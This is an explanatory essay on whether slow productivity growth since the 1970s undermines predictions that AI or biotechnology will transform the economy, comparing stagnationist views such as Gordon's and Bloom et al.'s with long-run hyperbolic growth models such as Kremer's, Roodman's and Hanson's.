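# Economic stagnation, past trends and predictions of transformative technology

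## What is being predicted and what has stagnated

A technology is transformative if it changes the economy and human life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology to do this within decades, and some of them expect economic growth to keep accelerating as a result. Sceptics reply that productivity, the output an economy gets from the labour and equipment it uses, has grown slowly in most rich countries since the early 1970s, except between about 1995 and 2004. Economists call a long period of slow growth like this stagnation, even though output per hour kept rising.

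*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) contrasts rapid progress in AI with slow productivity growth. In 2010 the best software mislabelled more than 30% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large test collection. By 2017 the figure was 2.2%, compared with about 5% for people. Investors put $589 million into private AI companies in 2012 and over $5 billion in 2016. In the same period, output per hour in the United States grew at less than half its earlier pace. The paper describes this as a return of the puzzle Robert Solow pointed out in 1987, when new technology was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The puzzle has persisted. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the growth economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks AI will probably be "the most transformative technology of the modern era" but still expects its large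 gains to arrive late.

### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output divided by the hours people work. It can rise because each worker has more machines and buildings to work with, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and capital yield more than before. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the latter. In growth rates:

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

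Suppose output per hour grows by 1.5% a year, capital per hour grows by 2%, and capital's share of income is 0.3. Capital deepening then accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for the other 0.9. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the growth that remains after counting labour and capital. This is why the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. Better technology and better management both raise TFP, and errors in the data also affect it.

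A striking invention can add little to measured productivity growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use self-driving vehicles as an example. About 3.5 million Americans drove for a living in private industry in 2016. If self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million people to do the same work, private employers outside farming would need 120 million workers to produce what had taken 122 million, and labour productivity would rise by 1.7%. Over ten years, that would add only 0.17 percentage points to annual growth, even though more than half of these driving jobs would disappear. This estimate excludes knock-on gains, such as those from sharing cars that would otherwise be parked 95% of the time, which may well be larger than the direct saving.

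Economists single out general-purpose technologies because of their knock-on gains. Such a technology spreads across the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The steam engine was first used to pump water out of coal mines, and later powered factory machinery, steamships and railways. The railways then needed standard time to run to a schedule. Electricity and computers are also general-purpose technologies, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is a good candidate to be another.

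### The record of slow growth

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Over a decade, the higher rate would raise output per hour by 32% and the lower rate by 14%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, had compiled figures. Average growth across those countries fell from 2.3% to 1.1%.

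The financial crisis does not account for the slowdown, which still appears in 28 of the 30 countries when 2008 and 2009 are left out. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A test of whether growth was the same in both periods gives a t-statistic of 2.9 for the United States and 7.2 for the whole group, where anything above about 2 counts as statistically significant. Economists still disagree about the causes. American growth has picked up to 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to the official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

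Over a longer period, American growth looks very steady. Income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, making it almost twenty times as high. (Income per person also depends on how many people work and for how long, so it can grow at a different rate from output per hour.) Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes Jones's list of inventions from that period: electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, and the internet. As far as Jones can tell, none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The computing power on an ordinary desk has risen about 100 million times since the early 1970s, without a comparable rise in its user's productivity. The post suggests that all these inventions may have been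 necessary just to keep growth at 2%.

Sceptics often cite the slowdown and the steady 2% growth together, although the two support different arguments. The slowdown suggests that technology now delivers less than it used to. The steady 2% suggests that even great inventions leave the growth rate roughly where it was, which would be a reason for doubt even if productivity had never slowed. An optimist who blames the slowdown on faulty statistics still has to explain why AI would raise the growth rate when electricity did not.

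### Three meanings of "singularity"

The boldest forecasts use the word singularity, and they use it for at least three things.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument behind most of these predictions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. The argument holds only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. It concerns the abilities of machines and leaves open how quickly they would change what farms, factories and hospitals produce.

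Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw the singularity as a limit to prediction. According to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first published the idea in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the best-known version, describes a point at which "our models must be discarded". People can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace people by a similar margin. People living before such a change would have little basis for predicting what came after it. Vinge credits the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use of the word, but von Neumann seems to have meant the general acceleration of technology, while Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. He based his date largely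 on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Growth economists use "singularity" more exactly, to mean a date at which output in a model becomes infinite. If an economy doubles in 40 years, then in 20, then in 10, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to 80 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 80. This kind of growth, in which the rate rises with the size of the economy, is called hyperbolic. Exponential growth keeps a constant percentage rate and never reaches infinity, however high the rate. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must fail before that date, when some limit it leaves out takes effect.

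None of these implies the others. Machines could improve themselves very quickly while construction, clinical trials and energy supply held economic growth to a few per cent a year. A growth model can also predict infinite output in finite time without assuming machines smarter than people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive hyperbolic growth from AI that can replace human workers, provided that investment can keep increasing the number of AI workers.

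Calling a technology transformative is a weaker claim than any of this. The change may take generations, ordinary models may be able to forecast it, and growth may settle at a new rate rather than keep rising. Some of the change might hardly show up in output. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that research using AI gives people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains matter more to human welfare than the effect on total growth. Jones compares AI with the inventions of the modern era, a lower bar than the Industrial Revolution.

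### How fast is explosive?

Explosive growth is a numerical forecast that falls between transformation and infinite growth. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as growth about ten times as fast as is usual in today's richest economies. Their exact test is whether inflation-adjusted world output in a given year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries from disasters, when output might rise by a third but only return to its previous level.

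Doubling times make the rates easier to compare. An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (US output per hour, 2005–2016) | 54 years | 1.14 |
| 2% (US income per person, long run) | 35 years | 1.22 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30% (explosive growth) | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

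At 2% annual growth, incomes double about twice in a lifetime, while at 30% the economy would nearly triple in four years. The explosive threshold applies to world output and the stagnation figures to output per hour worked or income per person, but the gap is so wide that this difference hardly matters. Whether American productivity will grow at 1.3% or 2.8% is disputed, but both rates are far below the explosive forecast.

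Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. They warn against confidence in this estimate, partly because it depends on economic models used well outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

### What stagnation might imply

A sceptic who cites slow growth may mean that it rules out a transformation, makes one less likely, or only delays one. An argument that refutes one of these claims often doesn't refute the others.

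Stagnation would rule out a transformation only if fast growth could not follow slow growth, and American history gives no reason to think it can't. Growth fell in the early 1970s and recovered in the mid-1990s, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the productivity figures alone would have given little warning of either change. They conclude that slow growth today does not exclude faster growth later. But the 1990s recovery only took growth to 2.8%, less than a tenth of the explosive threshold, so although it is evidence that growth can recover, it is not a precedent for explosive growth. Even Robert Gordon, among the best-known pessimists, expects some technological advance to continue, though he thinks low growth will remain normal.

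The claim that stagnation lowers the odds of a transformation is more moderate and harder to settle. It depends on whether slow growth is more likely if no transformation is coming than if one is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the difference is small, because firms need years to install a major technology and reorganise around it, and productivity may look poor in the meantime. Official forecasters have given the recent record more weight. The US Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of annual labour productivity growth from 1.8% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2017, which makes the projected economy almost $600 billion smaller at the end of the decade. Recent growth is a sensible basis for choosing between two modest rates, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of 30% growth.

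Jones argues that faster growth will be delayed because production depends on weak links, essential tasks of which the slowest limits total output however fast the others improve. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. On this view, growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the great majority of such tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the American economy. According to a Princeton summary (2026), the result is possible explosive growth "with a 75-year delay". The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change, according to its title page.

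A delay of that length is hard to distinguish from explosive growth never happening. Counted from 2026, 75 years end in 2101, just after the end of this century, and Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by then. Someone who accepts the delay and someone who thinks explosive growth is impossible would make the same bet about 2050 and nearly the same bet about 2100, even though they disagree about where the economy is heading. A forecast of transformation therefore needs a date before stagnation can count as evidence for or against it.

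There are four views on future growth. Gordon and those who agree with him expect slow growth to continue, partly because finding new ideas takes more and more research. Others find that, over thousands of years, growth mostly sped up as the world economy got larger, and think the acceleration could resume. A third group, including Erdil and Besiroglu, holds that growth depends on who does the research, so AI that can replace human researchers and workers could raise growth about tenfold. Jones and Tonetti also think AI could greatly speed up growth, but expect this to happen slowly while people still have to do the tasks that machines cannot.

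## The view that slow growth will continue

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has made the best-known case that growth will stay slow. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he doubts the assumption, held by most economists since the 1950s, that growth goes on indefinitely. There was almost no growth before 1750, so the rapid progress of the following 250 years may turn out to be a single episode in human history.

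### Gains that come only once

Gordon divides those 250 years into three industrial revolutions. Steam and railways came between 1750 and 1830. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor toilets came between 1870 and 1900, along with the modern chemical and oil industries. Computers, the web and mobile phones came after about 1960. Gordon thinks the inventions of 1870–1900 mattered most. They took decades to spread and led to others, such as aircraft and air conditioning. He credits them with the fast productivity growth that lasted until about 1972.

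Many of these gains could happen only once. After a country has moved most of its people from farms to cities, it has few left to move. Piped water ended the work of carrying water into the house, which had mostly fallen to women. Heating and air conditioning can keep a room comfortable all year, and a better system can't make it much more comfortable. These changes raised output or welfare as they spread, but stopped adding to growth once nearly everyone had them.

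In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon describes the fast growth of the 1996–2004 computer boom as a temporary exception and expects productivity growth to return, at best, to the lower rates of 1973–1996. The pickup in American productivity since late 2019 has not matched that boom.

Gordon also likes to give his audiences a choice, as the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop and running water, and give up everything since, or they can keep the iPhone and Facebook but lose running water and indoor toilets. Audiences laugh because the answer is obvious. The choice shows how valuable the older inventions are, but it compares about ten years of new products with one of the greatest improvements ever made to daily life. The new products of most decades before 1970 would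 also lose that comparison.

### Headwinds

In his forecast, Gordon assumes that innovation will continue at the pace of the two decades before 2007, then subtracts the effects of six "headwinds": demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and household and government debt. Together they would cut long-run American growth to half or less of the 1.9% a year recorded between 1860 and 2007. At half that rate, an economy takes 73 years to double. Consumption per person among the bottom 99% of earners could grow by less than 0.5% a year for decades.

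An ageing population reduces the hours worked per person, whatever technology people use. A good invention would not remove this drag on growth but could still outweigh it.

Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, compares periods that begin and end with the same unemployment rate. Total American output grew by 3.2% a year from 1970 to 2006 and by 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2016. Slower productivity growth explains only half of the drop. Total output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so the other half came from slower growth in hours. Gordon also describes the effect of robots and AI as evolutionary, because they were replacing workers slowly and in only a minority of industries. This describes the technology of 2018 and needs checking against newer systems.

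Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, popularised a similar diagnosis in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had long relied on "low-hanging fruit", easy gains such as free land, schooling for bright children who had previously gone without it, and major new technologies, and that it had used up most of them by the 1970s. Cowen expected the stagnation to end eventually, and the book's subtitle ends "and Will (Eventually) Feel Better". The investor Peter Thiel has similarly complained that computing has advanced quickly since about 1970 while most other technology has not.

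### How much research it takes to keep growing

If the easy gains have gone, each further gain should cost more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this. Their method rests on one equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. Many growth models assume that it stays constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever. If it falls, maintaining the same growth rate takes more and more researchers.

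For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure growth as average TFP growth in each decade. They measure research effort from spending on research and development (R&D) and on some other intangible products, such as software, books and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This keeps higher salaries alone from counting as more research. The measure also gives less weight to weaker recruits, who earn less.

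Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Most of that fall reflects the increase in effort, since slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of less than two. At this rate research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in the same period to keep the economy growing at the same pace.

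Figures for a whole economy might mislead if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Each product could then have the same number of people improving it as before, with the same results, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies.

Computer chips give the clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law. With continuous compounding this is a growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or about 35% a year. If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, effort in 2014 was about 18. The fall in research productivity follows in three steps:

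- In 1971, research productivity was 35% / 1 = 35%.
- In 2014, it was 35% / 18 = 1.9%.
- Over those 43 years it changed by −ln(18) / 43 = −0.067, a fall of about 6.7% a year.

Bloom and colleagues report 6.8%, because their factor is slightly above 18. The result depends on whose research is included. Research effort rose 8-fold under the narrowest definition that still covers the whole industry and 26-fold under the broadest. Bloom and colleagues also assume that Moore's law held steady. If it slowed, research productivity fell by more than they estimate.

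The results for crops vary more. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. The table shows how much research effort and research productivity changed from 1969 to 2009. The narrow measure counts only research on better seeds, and the broad measure adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, narrow | Research productivity, narrow | Effort, broad | Research productivity, broad |
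|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23 | −9.9% a year | × 5.3 | −6.2% a year |
| Soybeans | × 23 | −7.3% a year | × 7.3 | −4.4% a year |
| Cotton | × 11 | −3.4% a year | × 1.7 | +1.3% a year |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | −6.1% a year | × 2.0 | −3.3% a year |

Research on cotton became more productive on the broad measure. In every other case research productivity fell, although the size of the fall depends heavily on the definition. Bloom and colleagues also find that research productivity fell in medicine and in most of the listed American companies they studied. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up using the same method found similar declines among firms in Germany and China.

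Research productivity can fall rapidly even in a field that isn't running out of ideas. It fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips also improved far more. Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly rate of improvement. For chips this is 7% / 35%, or 0.2, so each 1% improvement made further progress about 0.2% harder. For the whole economy it is 5% / 1.5%, or more than 3. By this standard, chips were an unusually good field for research. Research productivity fell there because firms kept spending heavily on research, since better chips were useful almost everywhere.

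### From the record to a forecast

Together, Gordon's history and these measurements support the following argument:

1. Output per hour in rich countries has grown slowly since the early 1970s, except between about 1995 and 2004.
2. The causes are that the largest one-off gains are used up, that further growth takes ever more research, and that headwinds such as ageing hold output back.
3. *These causes will persist, and nothing new will offset them.* (This step carries the weight.)
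4. Output per hour will therefore continue to grow slowly.

The first two premises are about the past, and someone could accept both and still expect a boom. The third is a forecast, and it has some support. Research productivity fell through eight decades that included antibiotics, jet aircraft and the computer. Even the boom of the 1990s raised it only slightly, and by the 2000s it was lower than it had been in the 1980s. A decline that has continued through so many new technologies will probably not end by itself.

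However, falling research productivity does not by itself make growth slow. Of the 41-fold fall since the 1930s, a factor of about 5 came by the 1960s, when American productivity was growing quickly, and a factor of 8 came afterward. In the earlier period, research effort rose fast enough to make up for the fall. Growth slows when effort no longer rises fast enough to do this, which Bloom and colleagues suggest may have contributed to the recent slowdown.

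The forecast therefore also depends on the future supply of research. Doubling research effort every 13 years would mean about 14 times as much research in 50 years. That will be hard to sustain if people have to do all of it, because a country can't raise the share of its workers who do research indefinitely, and populations in many rich countries have nearly stopped growing. This is a stronger argument for slow growth than the past slowdown alone, because it gives a reason to expect slower growth in the future. It depends on research continuing to need people, and those who expect AI to do the research reject that assumption.

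Gordon's historical argument has a different gap. He is right that running water can transform a house only once, but this doesn't show that nothing of similar value remains to be invented. The railways were also a one-off, and electricity came after them. Gordon would reply that computers have already had their effect on growth, and that it was brief. But that is a judgement about computers, and applying it to AI or biotechnology requires evidence about those technologies.

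### Could the slowdown be an error in the statistics?

Some economists reject the premise that growth has been slow. People spend hours a day on search engines, social networks and free videos, which add little to measured output because users pay little or nothing for them. Companies also shift profits abroad on paper, which can make output at home look smaller. If statisticians are missing more and more of what the economy produces, productivity may have been growing faster than the figures show.

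American productivity growth slowed too much after 2004, compared with 1995–2004, for mismeasurement to be the main explanation. Mismeasurement could account for the whole slowdown only if, after a decade, statisticians were missing about 16% of output per hour in addition to anything they were already missing at the start.

The starting point matters because official figures have always left out part of the benefit of new products. A constant error affects the level of output but not its growth rate, so the error has to grow to create a false slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this point and cite four studies, using different data and methods, which found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown. One is by their co-author Chad Syverson, and another is by the economists David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf. Free services may well make life better than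 the figures suggest, and some of the slowdown may be an error, but most of it appears to be real.

### Are ideas the problem?

The second premise faces a more serious challenge. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from growth rather than counting them directly, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

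In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked American patents to confidential census records on firms from 1977 to 2021. They asked separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still come with growth. In their data too, R&D roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, but the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose.

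The link between firms' R&D spending and their patents also became stronger. A 1% increase in a firm's R&D was associated with about 0.26% more patents in the late 1970s and 0.48% more by the mid-2010s. Fort and colleagues caution that these estimates don't prove the spending caused the patents. They also tested whether firms were producing fewer patents for a given amount of research, and found a clear long-term decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test.

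An increase in trivial patents could produce the same pattern, so they repeated the analysis with two measures of patent quality. The first counted how often other inventors' patents cited a patent. The second counted breakthroughs, which are patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. Both measures also rose per dollar of R&D. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken over the period. The part of that growth that a firm's own patents and size do not explain did fall.

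Earlier studies may have reached a different conclusion because they looked at a shrinking part of the economy. Among listed companies, ordinary patents per dollar of R&D did fall. But manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12% as firms in information and professional services gained share. A study limited to manufacturers would miss most of the recent breakthroughs.

These results weaken the claim that inventors are running out of ideas, but many useful ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues accept that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. Their data also start in 1977, after the slowdown began, so they can't show whether ideas were easier to find in the 1950s.

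If research still produces good inventions, something else must be preventing them from raising output. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, attributes this to markets. A country becomes more productive when its firms improve and also when better firms take business from worse ones. The essay cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that American firms were improving about as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. It also cites Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, who attribute most of the decline in competition to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. The essay suggests that regulation might be protecting established firms, or that those firms might be using their market power to block rivals, but it doesn't conclude which is right.

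This explanation fits the evidence on crop yields better than the evidence on chips. Yields could stagnate despite successful research if farmers were slow to buy better seed. Transistors per chip measure the product itself, and maintaining the same rate of progress took about 18 times as much research even though chipmakers had strong reasons to adopt each improvement. Weak competition may explain part of the national slowdown, but some technologies do become harder to improve.

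Research may also have become less effective. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* suggests that faults in scientific institutions may be holding progress back. Bloom and colleagues mention that large firms may be spending more on protecting their existing products and that governments may have cut basic research as a share of national income.

These disputes matter more for predicting future growth than for describing past growth. If new ideas are scarce by nature, better policy can do little about it, and the third premise looks fairly safe. If the cause is regulation, weak competition or badly run research, slow growth will continue only as long as those problems do. They may last for decades, since the firms that benefit from weak competition will defend it, but that prediction depends on politics rather than the limits of technology.

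People can accept that ideas are getting harder to find without concluding that slow growth will continue. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on a forum about progress, argues that people also get better at finding them. If difficulty were all that mattered, hunter-gatherers would have made the fastest progress, since every easy idea was still available to them. According to the post, growth depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas or the ability to find them increases faster. Ability has increased faster over most of history, and the post describes the past fifty years as an aberration.

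## The view that long-run history points to acceleration

Despite the recent slowdown, economic growth has mostly accelerated over the past two thousand years. In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of the world economy took, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after AD 1 took about 1,000 years. The next ones took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. But the following doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

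Christiano accepts that growth has slowed. He thinks that assuming the slow growth of the past forty years will continue indefinitely is more speculative than expecting the older acceleration to resume. He guesses that the economy will be doubling every few years within roughly 20 to 80 years.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

This view rests on an equation in which growth gets faster as the economy gets larger. If y is the size of the economy or the population, then

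dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, a·y^b. When b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and the solution is the exponential curve y = y₀·e^(at), which is finite at every date. When b is above zero, the solution takes three steps:

1. Collect the y terms on one side: y^−(1+b) dy = a dt.
2. Integrate from the starting size y₀ at time 0: y₀^−b − y^−b = a·b·t.
3. Solve for y: y = (y₀^−b − a·b·t)^(−1/b).

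The quantity in brackets falls steadily and reaches zero when t = y₀^−b / (a·b). Because the power outside the brackets is negative, y goes to infinity at that moment. The starting growth rate, g, is a·y₀^b, so for any b above zero this happens after 1/(b·g) years. An economy that starts out growing at 3% a year would reach infinity in 67 years if b = 0.5 and in 667 years if b = 0.05.

The earlier example of doublings in 40, 20 and 10 years has b = 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^−b times as long as the one before, so with b = 0.5 it takes 71% as long.

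### The doomsday formula

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted this kind of curve to world population. They published the result in the journal *Science* as *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural limits. They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

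N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to b = 1.01, so the growth rate roughly doubled whenever the population did. The typical error was about 7%. By their calculation, Napoleon could have used the same formula to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

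In 1960, there were 66.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by that gives 2.8 billion people. The table compares this and two later values with United Nations (UN) estimates.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

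The formula worked well for about three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. Population fell behind the curve about halfway to the predicted date of November 13, 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts this at around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead in 1994. The day passed without the predicted catastrophe, as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported.

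The population figures test the formula much better than one uneventful Friday does, because the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years. Moving the date 5.5 years later and keeping the other constants still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number. Choosing new constants doesn't fix the formula either. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the population figures reasonably well, but that version implies that population growth rose from 0.8% a year in 1960 to 1.5% in 2020. Growth actually peaked in the early 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

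Any formula that reaches infinity has to fail eventually. This one failed because people became richer and had fewer children, not because of famine or overcrowding. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The UN expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News' *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

Von Foerster and his students had proposed cutting births to a little over two children per family, so they didn't regard the outcome as inevitable. It is also hard to tell how seriously they meant the paper. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes him defending the argument against critics without ever dropping his deadpan manner.

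The failure shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail to predict a change that is about to begin. It is weaker evidence about future output, because the formula predicted population, and output could accelerate without a population boom if something else did what extra people used to do.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer described the role of population in technological progress in a 1993 paper. Any number of people can use an invention at once, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster for everyone. In farming societies, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, because population grew until incomes fell back near subsistence. The extra people produced still more inventions.

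Suppose 100 million people improve technology enough each year to feed 0.05% more people. Once there are 200 million, they make twice as many improvements, and the population can grow by 0.1% a year. The growth rate is then proportional to population, which is the equation above with b = 1. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer estimated b at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, from population figures for the million years up to 1960.

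This seems to conflict with evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks. If doubling labour and capital doubles output, then doubling technology as well more than doubles it, and some of the extra output can pay for more research. In his worked example, growth can keep accelerating unless each 1% improvement in technology makes research spending at least 9% less productive. Adapting the American figures of Bloom and colleagues to his model, he estimates a loss of about 3%. Research can therefore become much less productive while total growth accelerates, as long as output keeps turning into more people, more equipment and more research.

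### Adding chance

Earlier studies mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman built chance into the process itself. In his model, an epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years, and the delay would affect everything that came later. Informally, the equation is

growth rate = s·y^b + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ covers losses or gains that don't depend on size, such as equipment wearing out. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman puts b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives 2047 as the median year in which output becomes infinite. The probability that this never happens is about 10^−69.

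Roodman calls infinite output a "crazy" result and doesn't expect it. The result could still be read as a sign that much faster growth is ahead, most likely because of AI. But the economy might also collapse. When he allows growth to use up natural resources in his model, an explosion in output can turn into an implosion. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

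Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts from the observation before. Only about a fifth would land in that range if the model included the right amount of randomness, so history appears smoother in these data than the model predicts. The early figures may be partly responsible, since historians often had to fill long gaps with educated guesses.

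Recent growth fits this pattern much less well. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Without random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, in 2019. Christiano's doubling times show a similar gap. With b = 0.55, the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975 should have been followed by doublings of about 10 and then 7 years, but these took 20 years and more than 20. Christiano acknowledges that the slowdown lies in the tail of what continuous acceleration would predict. In another version of his abstract, Roodman suggests that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

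Once its constants are set, the model's forecast also depends only on the current size of the economy, so it is the same whether growth over the previous fifty years was fast or slow. The model treats slow years as chance, with no lasting cause. But if growth slowed because people decided to have fewer children, that cause will still be there next year. The 2047 date is therefore hard to take seriously, even for someone who accepts the long-run acceleration.

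Roodman's stronger argument is that economists can easily explain acceleration, but standard models produce steady growth only if they assume that some input, such as population, grows steadily by itself. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate. Roodman therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be temporary, which leaves open whether faster or slower growth comes next.

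### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson fitted the same history with a series of jumps in the growth rate. He described two million years of output as the sum of several exponential curves, which he called growth modes, each with its own constant growth rate. Suppose one activity starts at 1,000 units and doubles every 100 years, while another starts at 1 unit and doubles every 10. The second hardly affects the total for decades, but it catches up with the first after about 111 years. The whole economy's growth rate then approaches that of the second activity, although neither activity's rate has changed.

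In Hanson's account, farming and then industry overtook older ways of living. He used the size and timing of past transitions to project another, after which the economy might double in days.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if growth comes in distinct modes, it might be slower for now than on a continuously accelerating curve, then suddenly become much faster. Steady growth since 1975 would then be normal, although a decline in growth would still be slightly awkward to explain. However, there have been only two or three transitions between modes from which to predict the next.

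In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the ancient record supports any precise pattern. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Garfinkel thinks a single rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic curve. Farming societies relied on plants and muscle for energy and did almost no organised research. Much of their growth came from clearing land and spreading crops and animals, so he suspects that Kremer overstates the role of invention.

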